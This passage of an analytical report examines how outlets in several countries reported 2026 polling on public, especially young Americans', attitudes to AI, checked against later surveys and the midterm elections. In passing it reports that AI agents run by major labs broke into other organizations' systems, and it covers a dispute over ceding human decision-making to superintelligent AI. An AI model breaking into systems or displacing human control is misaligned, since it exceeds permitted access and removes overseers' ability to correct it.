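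TechSpot wrote more cautiously that job loss was "a leading worry among concerned citizens". Even that claim can't be checked without a breakdown of the jobs answers by level of concern, which Pew didn't publish. TechRadar's stronger claim is also hard to reconcile with Pew's 2025 survey, in which 9% of the people who rated AI's risks as high gave jobs as the main reason. Jobs may have become a more common reason since then.

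Knight also wrote that age no longer seemed to play a role in expectations about jobs. The difference between young and middle-aged people has shrunk, but an 11-point gap remains between people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65. McClain and Park describe the oldest group as a bit less likely to expect job losses.

He was more helpful on other reasons for young people's unease, citing an earlier Pew study in which 61% of young adults thought AI could harm the ability to think creatively and 43% thought it would make solving problems harder. Axios also mentioned creativity and human connection. An improving job market would not relieve these worries, because they are about what AI does to the people who use it.

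Axios also put Pew's results next to its own figure of 27% of young people who had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. That figure looks less alarming in Talev's original report on the poll, because 61% knew nobody whom AI had replaced. Most young people, then, can't expect AI to cut jobs because they have seen it happen to a friend. They may have got the idea from the news, their own use of AI or a long and fruitless job search.

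Bloomberg's account handled the uncertainty well. According to Carrier Management, the effect of AI on hiring was hard to measure because companies had adopted it just as the economy weakened. It added that AI may automate some parts of a job but not others. But its opening sentence described young workers as "fearful" of widespread job losses, and many readers don't read much further.

### Whether the survey shows a gap between hype and public mood

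Journalists were describing an AI industry out of step with the public well before Pew released its results, which added new figures to that story. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported on 17 May that executives at several leading labs were surprised by the negative opinions and thought AI was as inevitable as the internet had been. Asked about the backlash, Rahul Vohra, who runs the AI email company Superhuman Mail, said, "We don't really see that." On 14 August TechRadar was already writing about billionaires who keep telling everyone to love AI. Two days later Wilkins wrote that young people hated the executives "passionately".

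The reported gap between the public and the AI industry could still be real, but Pew's August survey measured only the public's views. For the industry's views, TechRadar and the Post relied on a few famous executives, who disagree among themselves and are not necessarily typical of the people who build AI.

Pew's 2024 comparison of experts with the public would have been much better evidence. It included few company employees, but the share of them who were more excited than concerned was 43 points higher than the public's, too large a gap to dismiss. The articles by Axios, TechRadar and TechSpot didn't mention the comparison.

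It is harder to show that the gap between the public and the industry is growing. Among young adults it almost certainly is, unless people in the industry have lost enthusiasm just as fast. For the country as a whole, Pew's figures have been level since 2023. Axios cited YouGov polling in which negative views rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. This may be the same rise that Pew recorded rather than a longer one, because YouGov's starting point was in spring 2023, in the middle of the eight months when Pew's figure jumped.

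Not knowing the public's mood is also different from not knowing what to do about it. In May, Axios described some executives as apparently unaware of the hostility. By August, the Post described executives who talked about it constantly. Both accounts can be right, since they cover different people three months apart, but only the Axios account describes an industry that has lost touch. Zuckerberg and Amodei had noticed the problem and were publicly arguing about it.

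TechRadar was right to point out that executives' promises about jobs conflicted with public opinion. Bezos predicted a shortage of workers and Zuckerberg expected employment to grow, but only 5% of Americans surveyed thought AI would lead to more jobs.

But the 71% who expected fewer jobs were siding with Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, in an argument within the industry. The word "hype" is also a bit misleading, because it suggests that people think the technology is overrated. Someone who thought AI was useless would have little reason to expect it to eliminate jobs over the next 20 years. Many of the people Pew surveyed seem to believe that AI will be powerful, but to doubt that they will be the ones who gain from it.

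## How European, Indian and Chinese outlets reported the survey

Pew surveyed only Americans, so outlets abroad needed other sources for data on their own readers. The Next Web and Euronews added results from European surveys, while ThePrint in India and ifeng Tech in China gave no figures for their own countries.

The Next Web published Stan's report on 19 August, the day after Pew's release, and ThePrint published its article the same day. Euronews published Lahiri's *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) on 20 August, and ifeng Tech published its article on the evening of 21 August.

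| Outlet | Taken from Pew | Added | Local comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Next Web | Concern and expected job losses, mainly among under-30s | Research on hiring by startups | A European Commission survey of 18 member states |
| Euronews | Concern among all adults and under-30s | CNBC's poll on trust in AI leaders | Surveys by EY and Verian |
| ThePrint | Concern and expected job losses, plus earlier Pew findings on society and creativity | Nothing from outside Pew | None, apart from a link to a story about India's exposure to AI job risks |
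| ifeng Tech | The majority of under-30s and the "over 70%" expecting fewer jobs | WIRED's account of the executives' quarrel | None |

### How they used Pew's figures

ThePrint stayed closest to Pew. It gave all three answers to the question about feelings, including the middle one that several American reports left out. Its headline said young Americans saw "more risk than reward" in AI, which goes beyond the August questions. The headline does fit Pew's February survey, in which far more under-30s expected AI to affect society negatively than positively. ThePrint also cited that finding but attributed it to "a June survey", June being when Pew published it. Readers could easily think all the answers came from the same interviews.

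ThePrint also reported that around 20% of young adults thought chatbots hurt their creativity and that about as many thought they improved it. But like several American outlets, it called job fears a major factor in Americans' growing unease, a claim that Pew's figures don't establish.

ifeng Tech never named Pew, referring only to "the latest survey". It said the share of young Americans who were more concerned than excited had risen by "24%" in five years. The share went from 31% to 55%, which is 24 percentage points, or a relative increase of 77%. A reader who took "24%" literally would conclude that about 44% had already been concerned in 2021. The article left out the national figure of 52%.

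In its headline, ifeng Tech asked why young Americans increasingly disliked AI and announced that Silicon Valley executives had started quarreling. Most of the article covered that quarrel and WIRED's view that AI's effects on people's lives had caused the hostility, with the survey as background.

Stan wrote that among under-30s "the job numbers moved faster" than concern, but concern had risen more over those two years. Stan also wrote, mistakenly, that workers established in their careers had grown more positive about AI. Bloomberg seems to have made the same mistake.

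The three outlets that gave the national trend all compared 2026 with 2021, as most American reports did. None of the three mentioned that the figure had been level since 2023.

### Distrust on both sides of the Atlantic

Euronews made the largest claim about trust. Lahiri's article opened by saying surveys on both sides of the Atlantic showed that the public was "more wary than wowed" by AI and also distrusted the executives promoting it.

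Lahiri took all the evidence about executives from CNBC's poll of Americans. He described the participants only as "1,088 respondents", without mentioning that they were all aged 18 to 34, so a European reader would probably have assumed that 75% of all Americans distrusted Dario Amodei. None of the European results in the article was about AI companies or the people who run them.

Verian's polling for the European Commission also found more positive than negative views of AI. In it, 55% of EU citizens expected AI to affect daily life positively over the next 20 years, and 35% expected a negative effect. Views of AI at work were more favorable, with 62% in favor and 32% against. The Commission presented what appears to be the same workplace survey as a sign that most Europeans support using AI on the job.

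Europeans were gloomier about employment, and 66% thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. In a separate 2025 study by the consulting firm EY, 42% of European employees worried about AI putting jobs at risk. Lahiri gave no date for the Verian figures, so readers could not tell how old they were when comparing them with Pew's from June 2026.

Euronews had already published a more relevant European comparison. In April 2025, it reported on a survey by the research firm Opinium in five European countries. Only 46% of the public felt positive about businesses using new technology, while 79% of businesses believed the public trusted technology (Euronews, 2025). The survey was about new technology in general, but unlike Pew's August survey, it measured both sides of the gap that journalists were describing.

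Lahiri concluded that Europeans were somewhat more open to AI than Americans and also more inclined to demand regulation. Other polls support the first claim, as the international comparisons below show. The second rests on the 84% of Europeans who said AI needs careful management, but the article gave no comparable American figure. Its only American result on regulation was that 36% wanted an independent expert body to set the rules, which does not measure how many Americans want AI regulated.

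Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI from a Stanford University institute, cites a survey in which more Americans said federal regulation would not go far enough (41%) than said it would go too far (27%). But only 31% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%.

Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* interpreted European opinion much as Lahiri did, calling the demand for guardrails "a constructive mandate, not a backlash". This description fits Verian's results better than the opening of the Euronews article does.

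### The European Commission survey

The Next Web took its comparison from a survey the European Commission carried out in 18 of the 27 EU member states in spring 2026. According to Stan, fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated people. About 54% of respondents used AI in some form, and roughly 27% of workers used it for their jobs. Students reported saving the most time, at nine hours a month.

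Stan did not give the sample size, the wording of the questions or the share of people who feared displacement. The missing share matters most, because fear could be highest among the young at 20% or at 70%, which would be very different findings.

The figure for use at work is close to the European Commission's (2025) earlier finding that 30% of workers used AI tools, based on answers from more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states. But a European Central Bank survey of 11 euro area countries, described in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), put use among workers at 52% in 2026, up from 26% two years earlier.

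Differences in country and definition could both explain some of that gap, since one survey might count any use and another only use for work tasks. Data.europa.eu, the EU's open data site, gives a Eurostat figure of 32.7% of the general population who had used generative AI in the previous three months. That is well below Stan's 54%, though "AI in some form" covers more than chatbots and image generators.

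The time savings are also hard to reconcile. The central bank's economists found a median saving of three hours a week, or about 13 hours a month. If both surveys are right, the typical worker using AI saved more time than students did, even though students saved the most of any group in the Commission's survey. Both figures rely on people's estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, so neither is very reliable.

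Stan also wrote that the people most afraid of displacement were "the heaviest users". That is probably true of young people, who were about 20 percentage points more likely to use AI in the central bank's survey. It is wrong about less educated people, only 37% of whom used AI, compared with 61% of highly educated respondents.

### Whether Europe shows "the same picture"

Stan concluded that Europe "is not a calmer picture, it is the same one", but the two surveys can't show that. Pew measured how common concern and pessimism about jobs were, while the Commission finding Stan cited was about which groups feared displacement most.

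The American results look different even on that narrower point. Pew Research Center found young Americans about as likely to expect job losses as people aged 30 to 64. If the Commission asked people about their own jobs, the closest American evidence suggests the opposite. The Annenberg center found in the spring that under-30s were less worried about losing work to AI than people in their 30s and 40s.

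Not all the European evidence singles out the young as pessimists. CESSDA, a network of European social science data archives, describes survey results in which younger respondents were slightly more optimistic about technology than older ones, though positive expectations did not dominate in any age group. These results don't contradict the Commission's finding, since a young person can be optimistic about technology and still fear for an entry-level job, but they make the claim of "the same picture" harder to defend.

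Pew Research Center asked the same question in 25 countries for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which allows a fair comparison between them. The survey included India and the large European countries but not China. In the United States, 50% were more concerned than excited. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that only Italy matched that share. Greece was close behind, at about half.

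Concern varied across Europe, but most of the European countries in the survey were less concerned than the United States. Two other international polls had similar results. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* bases the finding in its title on a comparison of nine countries. In a June 2026 poll reported by GZERO Media (2026), people in the United States and Canada were the most negative about whether AI would make society better, followed by those in France, Britain and Germany.

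Pew published a larger comparison on 17 September 2026, a month after The Next Web's article. Lippert and colleagues (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, surveyed 37 countries and asked about both feelings and jobs. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reported these results, where the median is the figure for the middle country when all 37 are ranked:

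| Answer | United States (%) | Median of 37 countries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More concerned than excited | 52 | 37 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 37 | 41 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 71 | 46 |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 5 | 9 |
| Not sure about jobs | 14 | 25 |

Only South Koreans and Australians, both at 76%, were more likely than Americans to expect fewer jobs, so no European country in the survey had a larger share expecting this than the United States.

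Concern in some other places may have come close to the American level. Verian's 66% for the EU is only 5 points below Pew's American figure, though the wording was different. In Britain, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* (Desmarais, 2026) reported a King's College London survey of over 4,500 people in which seven in ten worried about the economic effects of AI job losses. Stan's claim fits concern about jobs better than it fits feelings about AI as a whole.

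South Korea shows why general concern about AI should be kept separate from the expectation that it will cut jobs. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed. A year later, South Korea tied for the highest share expecting fewer jobs. Koreans may have grown more concerned over that year, but the gap is so wide that many probably expect AI to cut jobs without being mainly worried about it. The Next Web set a survey about job fears beside one about general concern, but the two may not measure the same mood.

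The September survey can't show whether job fears are growing in Europe either, because, according to TechSpot, Pew had previously asked the jobs question only in the United States. Pew's data also suggest that the Commission's finding about less-educated people may not hold everywhere. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect job losses, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure.

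The same opinions can produce opposite headlines. On 19 September, Euronews' *Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds* (2026) covered a worldwide study, apparently Pew's. Three days later, Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026) reported a Gallup survey, also of 37 countries, in which optimism about AI outweighed concern. Both can be right, because someone can be optimistic about AI overall and still expect it to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup also found high levels of worry in Western countries.

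### Opinion in India and China

A comparison with India would have changed ThePrint's story by showing that young Americans felt very differently about AI from most Indians. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, well under half the American share.

That difference may be shrinking. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness about AI rose 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, while excitement rose 2 points. The figures come from the polling firm Ipsos, which surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025.

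Evidence on Indian expectations about jobs is weaker. According to the Stanford report, more than 60% of people in India, South Korea and four other countries expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated. But the chart printed with that claim is about a different question, whether to put innovation or regulation first. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Pew's 2026 survey, in which 76% of South Koreans expected fewer jobs.

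ifeng Tech's coverage included no comparison with China, but the Ipsos data in the Stanford report provide one. Respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country said such products made them nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. In China, 78% expected AI to help them get things done in less time, compared with 56% across all the countries. Chinese respondents were also among the most hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs and on the job market. In the United States, 33% thought AI would make their jobs better, below the global average of 40%.

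More experience with AI at work might be one reason people in China and India appear keener on it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne survey that the Stanford report also cites, over 80% of employees in the two countries used AI at work regularly, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. But the survey was online, and according to the report, such surveys can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. That could make both countries look keener on AI than they are.

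Chinese optimism about jobs varies with age. S&P Global (2026) found that only 9% of Chinese people aged 18 to 24 strongly agreed that AI could someday eliminate their job, and that Chinese adults under 35 felt less threatened than Americans of the same age. But among people aged 55 and over, 55% in China agreed at least somewhat that AI could cost them their job, compared with 35% in the United States.

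## What later polls and the November elections showed

Polls published between September and December 2026 mostly supported the August reports that young Americans had turned against AI. But Gallup and Pew both released results in the fall from interviews they had done before August. Those results can be used to check Pew's August figures, but not to measure any later change in opinion.

### The Bentley-Gallup survey

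Bentley University and the polling firm Gallup survey Americans about business every year. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which Gallup published in September, reported that 39% of adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 36% to 47%, the largest increase of any age group. Only 9% of all adults thought AI did more good than harm, and 52% thought it did equal amounts of both.

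Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults between 4 and 11 May, about six weeks before Pew's survey. It uses its own randomly recruited panel, so its results independently support Pew's finding about young adults.

Gallup reported that attitudes toward AI improved for two years before they cooled, but Pew's national figures barely moved during that time. The table gives the percentage who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good and the percentage who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI.

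| Year | Gallup, all adults | Pew, all adults | Gallup, 18–29 | Pew, 18–29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 40 | 52 | 30 | 42 |
| 2024 | 31 | 51 | 27 | 39 |
| 2025 | 31 | 50 | 36 | 47 |
| 2026 | 39 | 52 | 47 | 55 |

Among adults under 30, the Gallup and Pew trends are almost the same, with both falling 3 points in the first year and then rising by similar amounts. The trends differ among older people. If under-30s make up about a fifth of adults, the share of over-30s who saw more harm than good fell about 13 points in Gallup's surveys between 2023 and 2025, while concern among over-30s in Pew's surveys fell only about 4 points. Gallup (2025) also found that people over 30 accounted for most of the decline.

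The most likely reason Gallup's and Pew's results differ is the wording of their questions. Gallup asks what AI does, while Pew asks how its growing use makes people feel. Someone who was frightened in 2023 and then saw little harm done could move to Gallup's middle answer while still feeling uneasy about the future. Gallup's question about jobs fits this explanation. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, about three in four people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so their view of the future hadn't improved along with their view of the present. To confirm this explanation, a pollster would have to ask the same people both questions.

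Gallup found that by May 2026, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 10 years, up from 73% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. Gallup finished polling two weeks before Huang's interview, the first of the reassurances that TechRadar judged ineffective, so the increase isn't evidence that those reassurances failed.

The timing of Gallup's polls gives some support to the claim by Baker, an investor, that Amodei's warnings caused the backlash. Gallup's 2025 interviews ended on 12 May, 16 days before Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs, so the whole increase came in the year after it. But hiring of young people was also weak that year, and the share of young adults who believe AI does more harm than good had already risen 9 points the year before.

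Amodei had instead blamed the backlash on general distrust, and Gallup found that young adults had grown more distrustful, at least of businesses using AI. The share of under-30s with some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. But people may trust businesses less because they have come to dislike AI, so the distrust could be as much a result of the backlash as a cause.

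### Whether AI is moving too fast

By the fall, AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems, and some industry leaders were calling for slower development. On 13 October, Hendrix (2026) compared five national polls for Tech Policy Press in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Answer counted | All (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
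| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77 | Not published | Not published |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
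| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Stop or slow down | 55 | 68 | 41 |

Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what AI companies should do, in polls taken little more than a week apart. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55% in CBS's. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down work on "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", while CBS gave no reason for slowing down and no point at which work would resume. A pause for a safety check is easier to agree to than an indefinite halt. Most of the 22-point gap came from people who wanted companies to stop, 30% in Quinnipiac's poll and 12% in CBS's. The shares who wanted them to slow down were close, at 47% and 43%.

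Wording may not explain the whole gap, because Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers and YouGov interviews online volunteers. YouGov's two polls are easier to compare with each other. In early October, 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, but two weeks earlier only 55% had wanted American companies to stop or slow down. Some people probably think AI is moving too fast but worry that China would overtake the United States if American companies held back. The Economist's poll covered only registered voters, which could also explain part of the difference.

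These polls do not clearly show that the events of the summer and fall made the country as a whole keener on slowing AI down. YouGov (2026) had already found 71% saying AI was moving too fast on 9–11 May. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February, when 16% were not sure. Excluding those who were unsure, Pew's figure would have been 75%, higher than AP-NORC's 64% in September, when almost everyone gave an opinion.

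In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, that 5-point gap had grown to 23 points. Pew's June survey had found a 7-point gap on its question about feelings, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited, as Roser reports.

### AI's effect on society and health

The best later check on the August findings about age is a poll of 2,545 randomly recruited adults conducted from 9 to 13 October (ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 2026). According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good. Among people under 30, 65% thought it was bad, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

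The October poll is much better evidence than Pew's survey for the Washington Post's August claim that Americans see AI as a negative force for humanity. But respondents viewed AI's effect on their own lives differently from its effect on society. Half said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad, which would not have supported a headline about hatred of AI.

In September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Unlike CNBC's poll, Quinnipiac's covered adults of all ages and recorded four levels of trust. Its result shows that distrust extends well beyond the young, but Quinnipiac asked about AI leaders as a group, so the poll can't show whether people trust Altman more than Amodei.

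In October, Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 45% of under-30s expected the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment to worsen patients' health, up from 29% in 2022. Only 31% expected it to improve health. The answers come from the same 3,488 people Pew interviewed in June, so this report does not independently confirm the earlier one. If the young respondents happened to be unusually pessimistic, both reports would exaggerate young adults' pessimism.

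The figures show that young people's pessimism extends to medicine, where AI companies often promise the largest benefits. Adults as a whole were almost evenly split, with 37% expecting better health and 36% worse, much as in 2022. As with general concern, the national figures hid changes by age. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting better health had risen 8 points to 42%. Amodei hoped that real medical advances would win people over, but these figures suggest that young people would be harder to convince than older people.

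### Why people use AI they say they dislike

In *People really hate AI, so why can't they get enough?*, published in MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2026) argued that people are less hostile to AI than to the way companies push it on them. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Heaven cited evidence that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May, Google's Gemini had 950 million in July, and half of American adults use a chatbot. Heaven thought it unlikely that the users and the critics were separate groups.

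American data support him on that point. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in its spring survey that 47% of light AI users and 34% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. About 15% of respondents had not used AI, so roughly five in six of the people with negative expectations were users.

The growth in use shows that people find AI useful or hard to avoid, but not what they dislike about it. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026), another report from its May survey, gives Heaven's argument some support. It found that 75% of respondents accepted businesses using AI to help employees brainstorm or draft ads, as long as the businesses disclosed it, but 62% objected to AI-generated people or voices in ads even with disclosure. People distinguished between uses of AI rather than rejecting all of them. Still, they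 objected to AI replacing people, which is not quite the same as being tired of companies pushing it.

Other common worries are about AI itself. Rainie and Anderson (2026) found in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. Among users, 51% felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts, and 39% felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers. These worries would remain even if companies stopped putting AI into every product. Most users also described generally positive experiences, such as learning new things.

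People may also use AI because an employer or a school expects it. Pew Research Center found that work and searching for information were the two most common uses of chatbots. But Rainie and Anderson found that 49% of adults without jobs had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, compared with 65% of all adults. NORC (2026) also found that daily use in people's personal lives rose from 15% in April 2025 to 21% in November.

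Pressure from employers therefore can't explain all of the growth. Pressure from schools is harder to rule out, because adults without jobs include students as well as retirees. Among workers, the figures don't separate people whose managers require them to use a chatbot from people who use one to finish early. A pollster could ask people whether they would stop using AI if nobody expected them to use it, and whether they mind AI features they can't switch off as much as chatbots they choose to open.

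### What leaders said after August

In September, Amodei went beyond warning about AI's dangers and called on the industry to moderate its pace of development. Hendrix connects this call to the break-ins by AI agents, not to opinion polls. Many Americans already supported a slower pace, since most had thought months earlier that AI was moving too fast.

President Trump refused, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. According to WOND Radio's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), which carries ABC's report, Trump also called warnings about AI a "hoax". He met technology leaders at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

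September was a reasonable test of Baker's theory that warnings turn the public against AI, because people heard about both the break-ins and Amodei's call to slow down. In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of the month, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Views of AI's risks may have changed more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18–21 September, reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Warnings may make people more worried about AI's risks without changing how they expect it to affect their daily lives.

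On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

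Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it do a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Three months after Zuckerberg complained about talk of doom, Meta's AI chief was publicly defending human control against a danger that people worried about doom had long described. Zuckerberg's essay had also included that danger, so this was more a change of emphasis than a new belief. It is also easier for a company to promise publicly to keep humans in charge than to slow down, which is what Amodei had asked for.

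### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), described AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats also attacked the Trump administration for resisting AI regulation, according to a Washington Post report that Hendrix cites.

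The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to have determined how people voted, except in some local races and ballot measures. This is consistent with the polls, because someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still vote on prices or on their opinion of the president. Voters' feelings about AI are most likely to matter in local contests, since these can involve a particular data center. In the October poll for ABC and the Post, about two-thirds of adults opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities.

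Transformer also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favoring AI safety did well. Because a group's record depends on which candidates it backs, these results only tentatively suggest that the industry's spending could not make it popular. Democrats won easily that year, so a group that had backed more of them would look successful even if no voter had thought about AI.

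The elections' effect on AI policy may be larger than AI's effect on the results. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas, which don't require the president's approval. AI executives may therefore have to answer questions under oath well before any new law passes.
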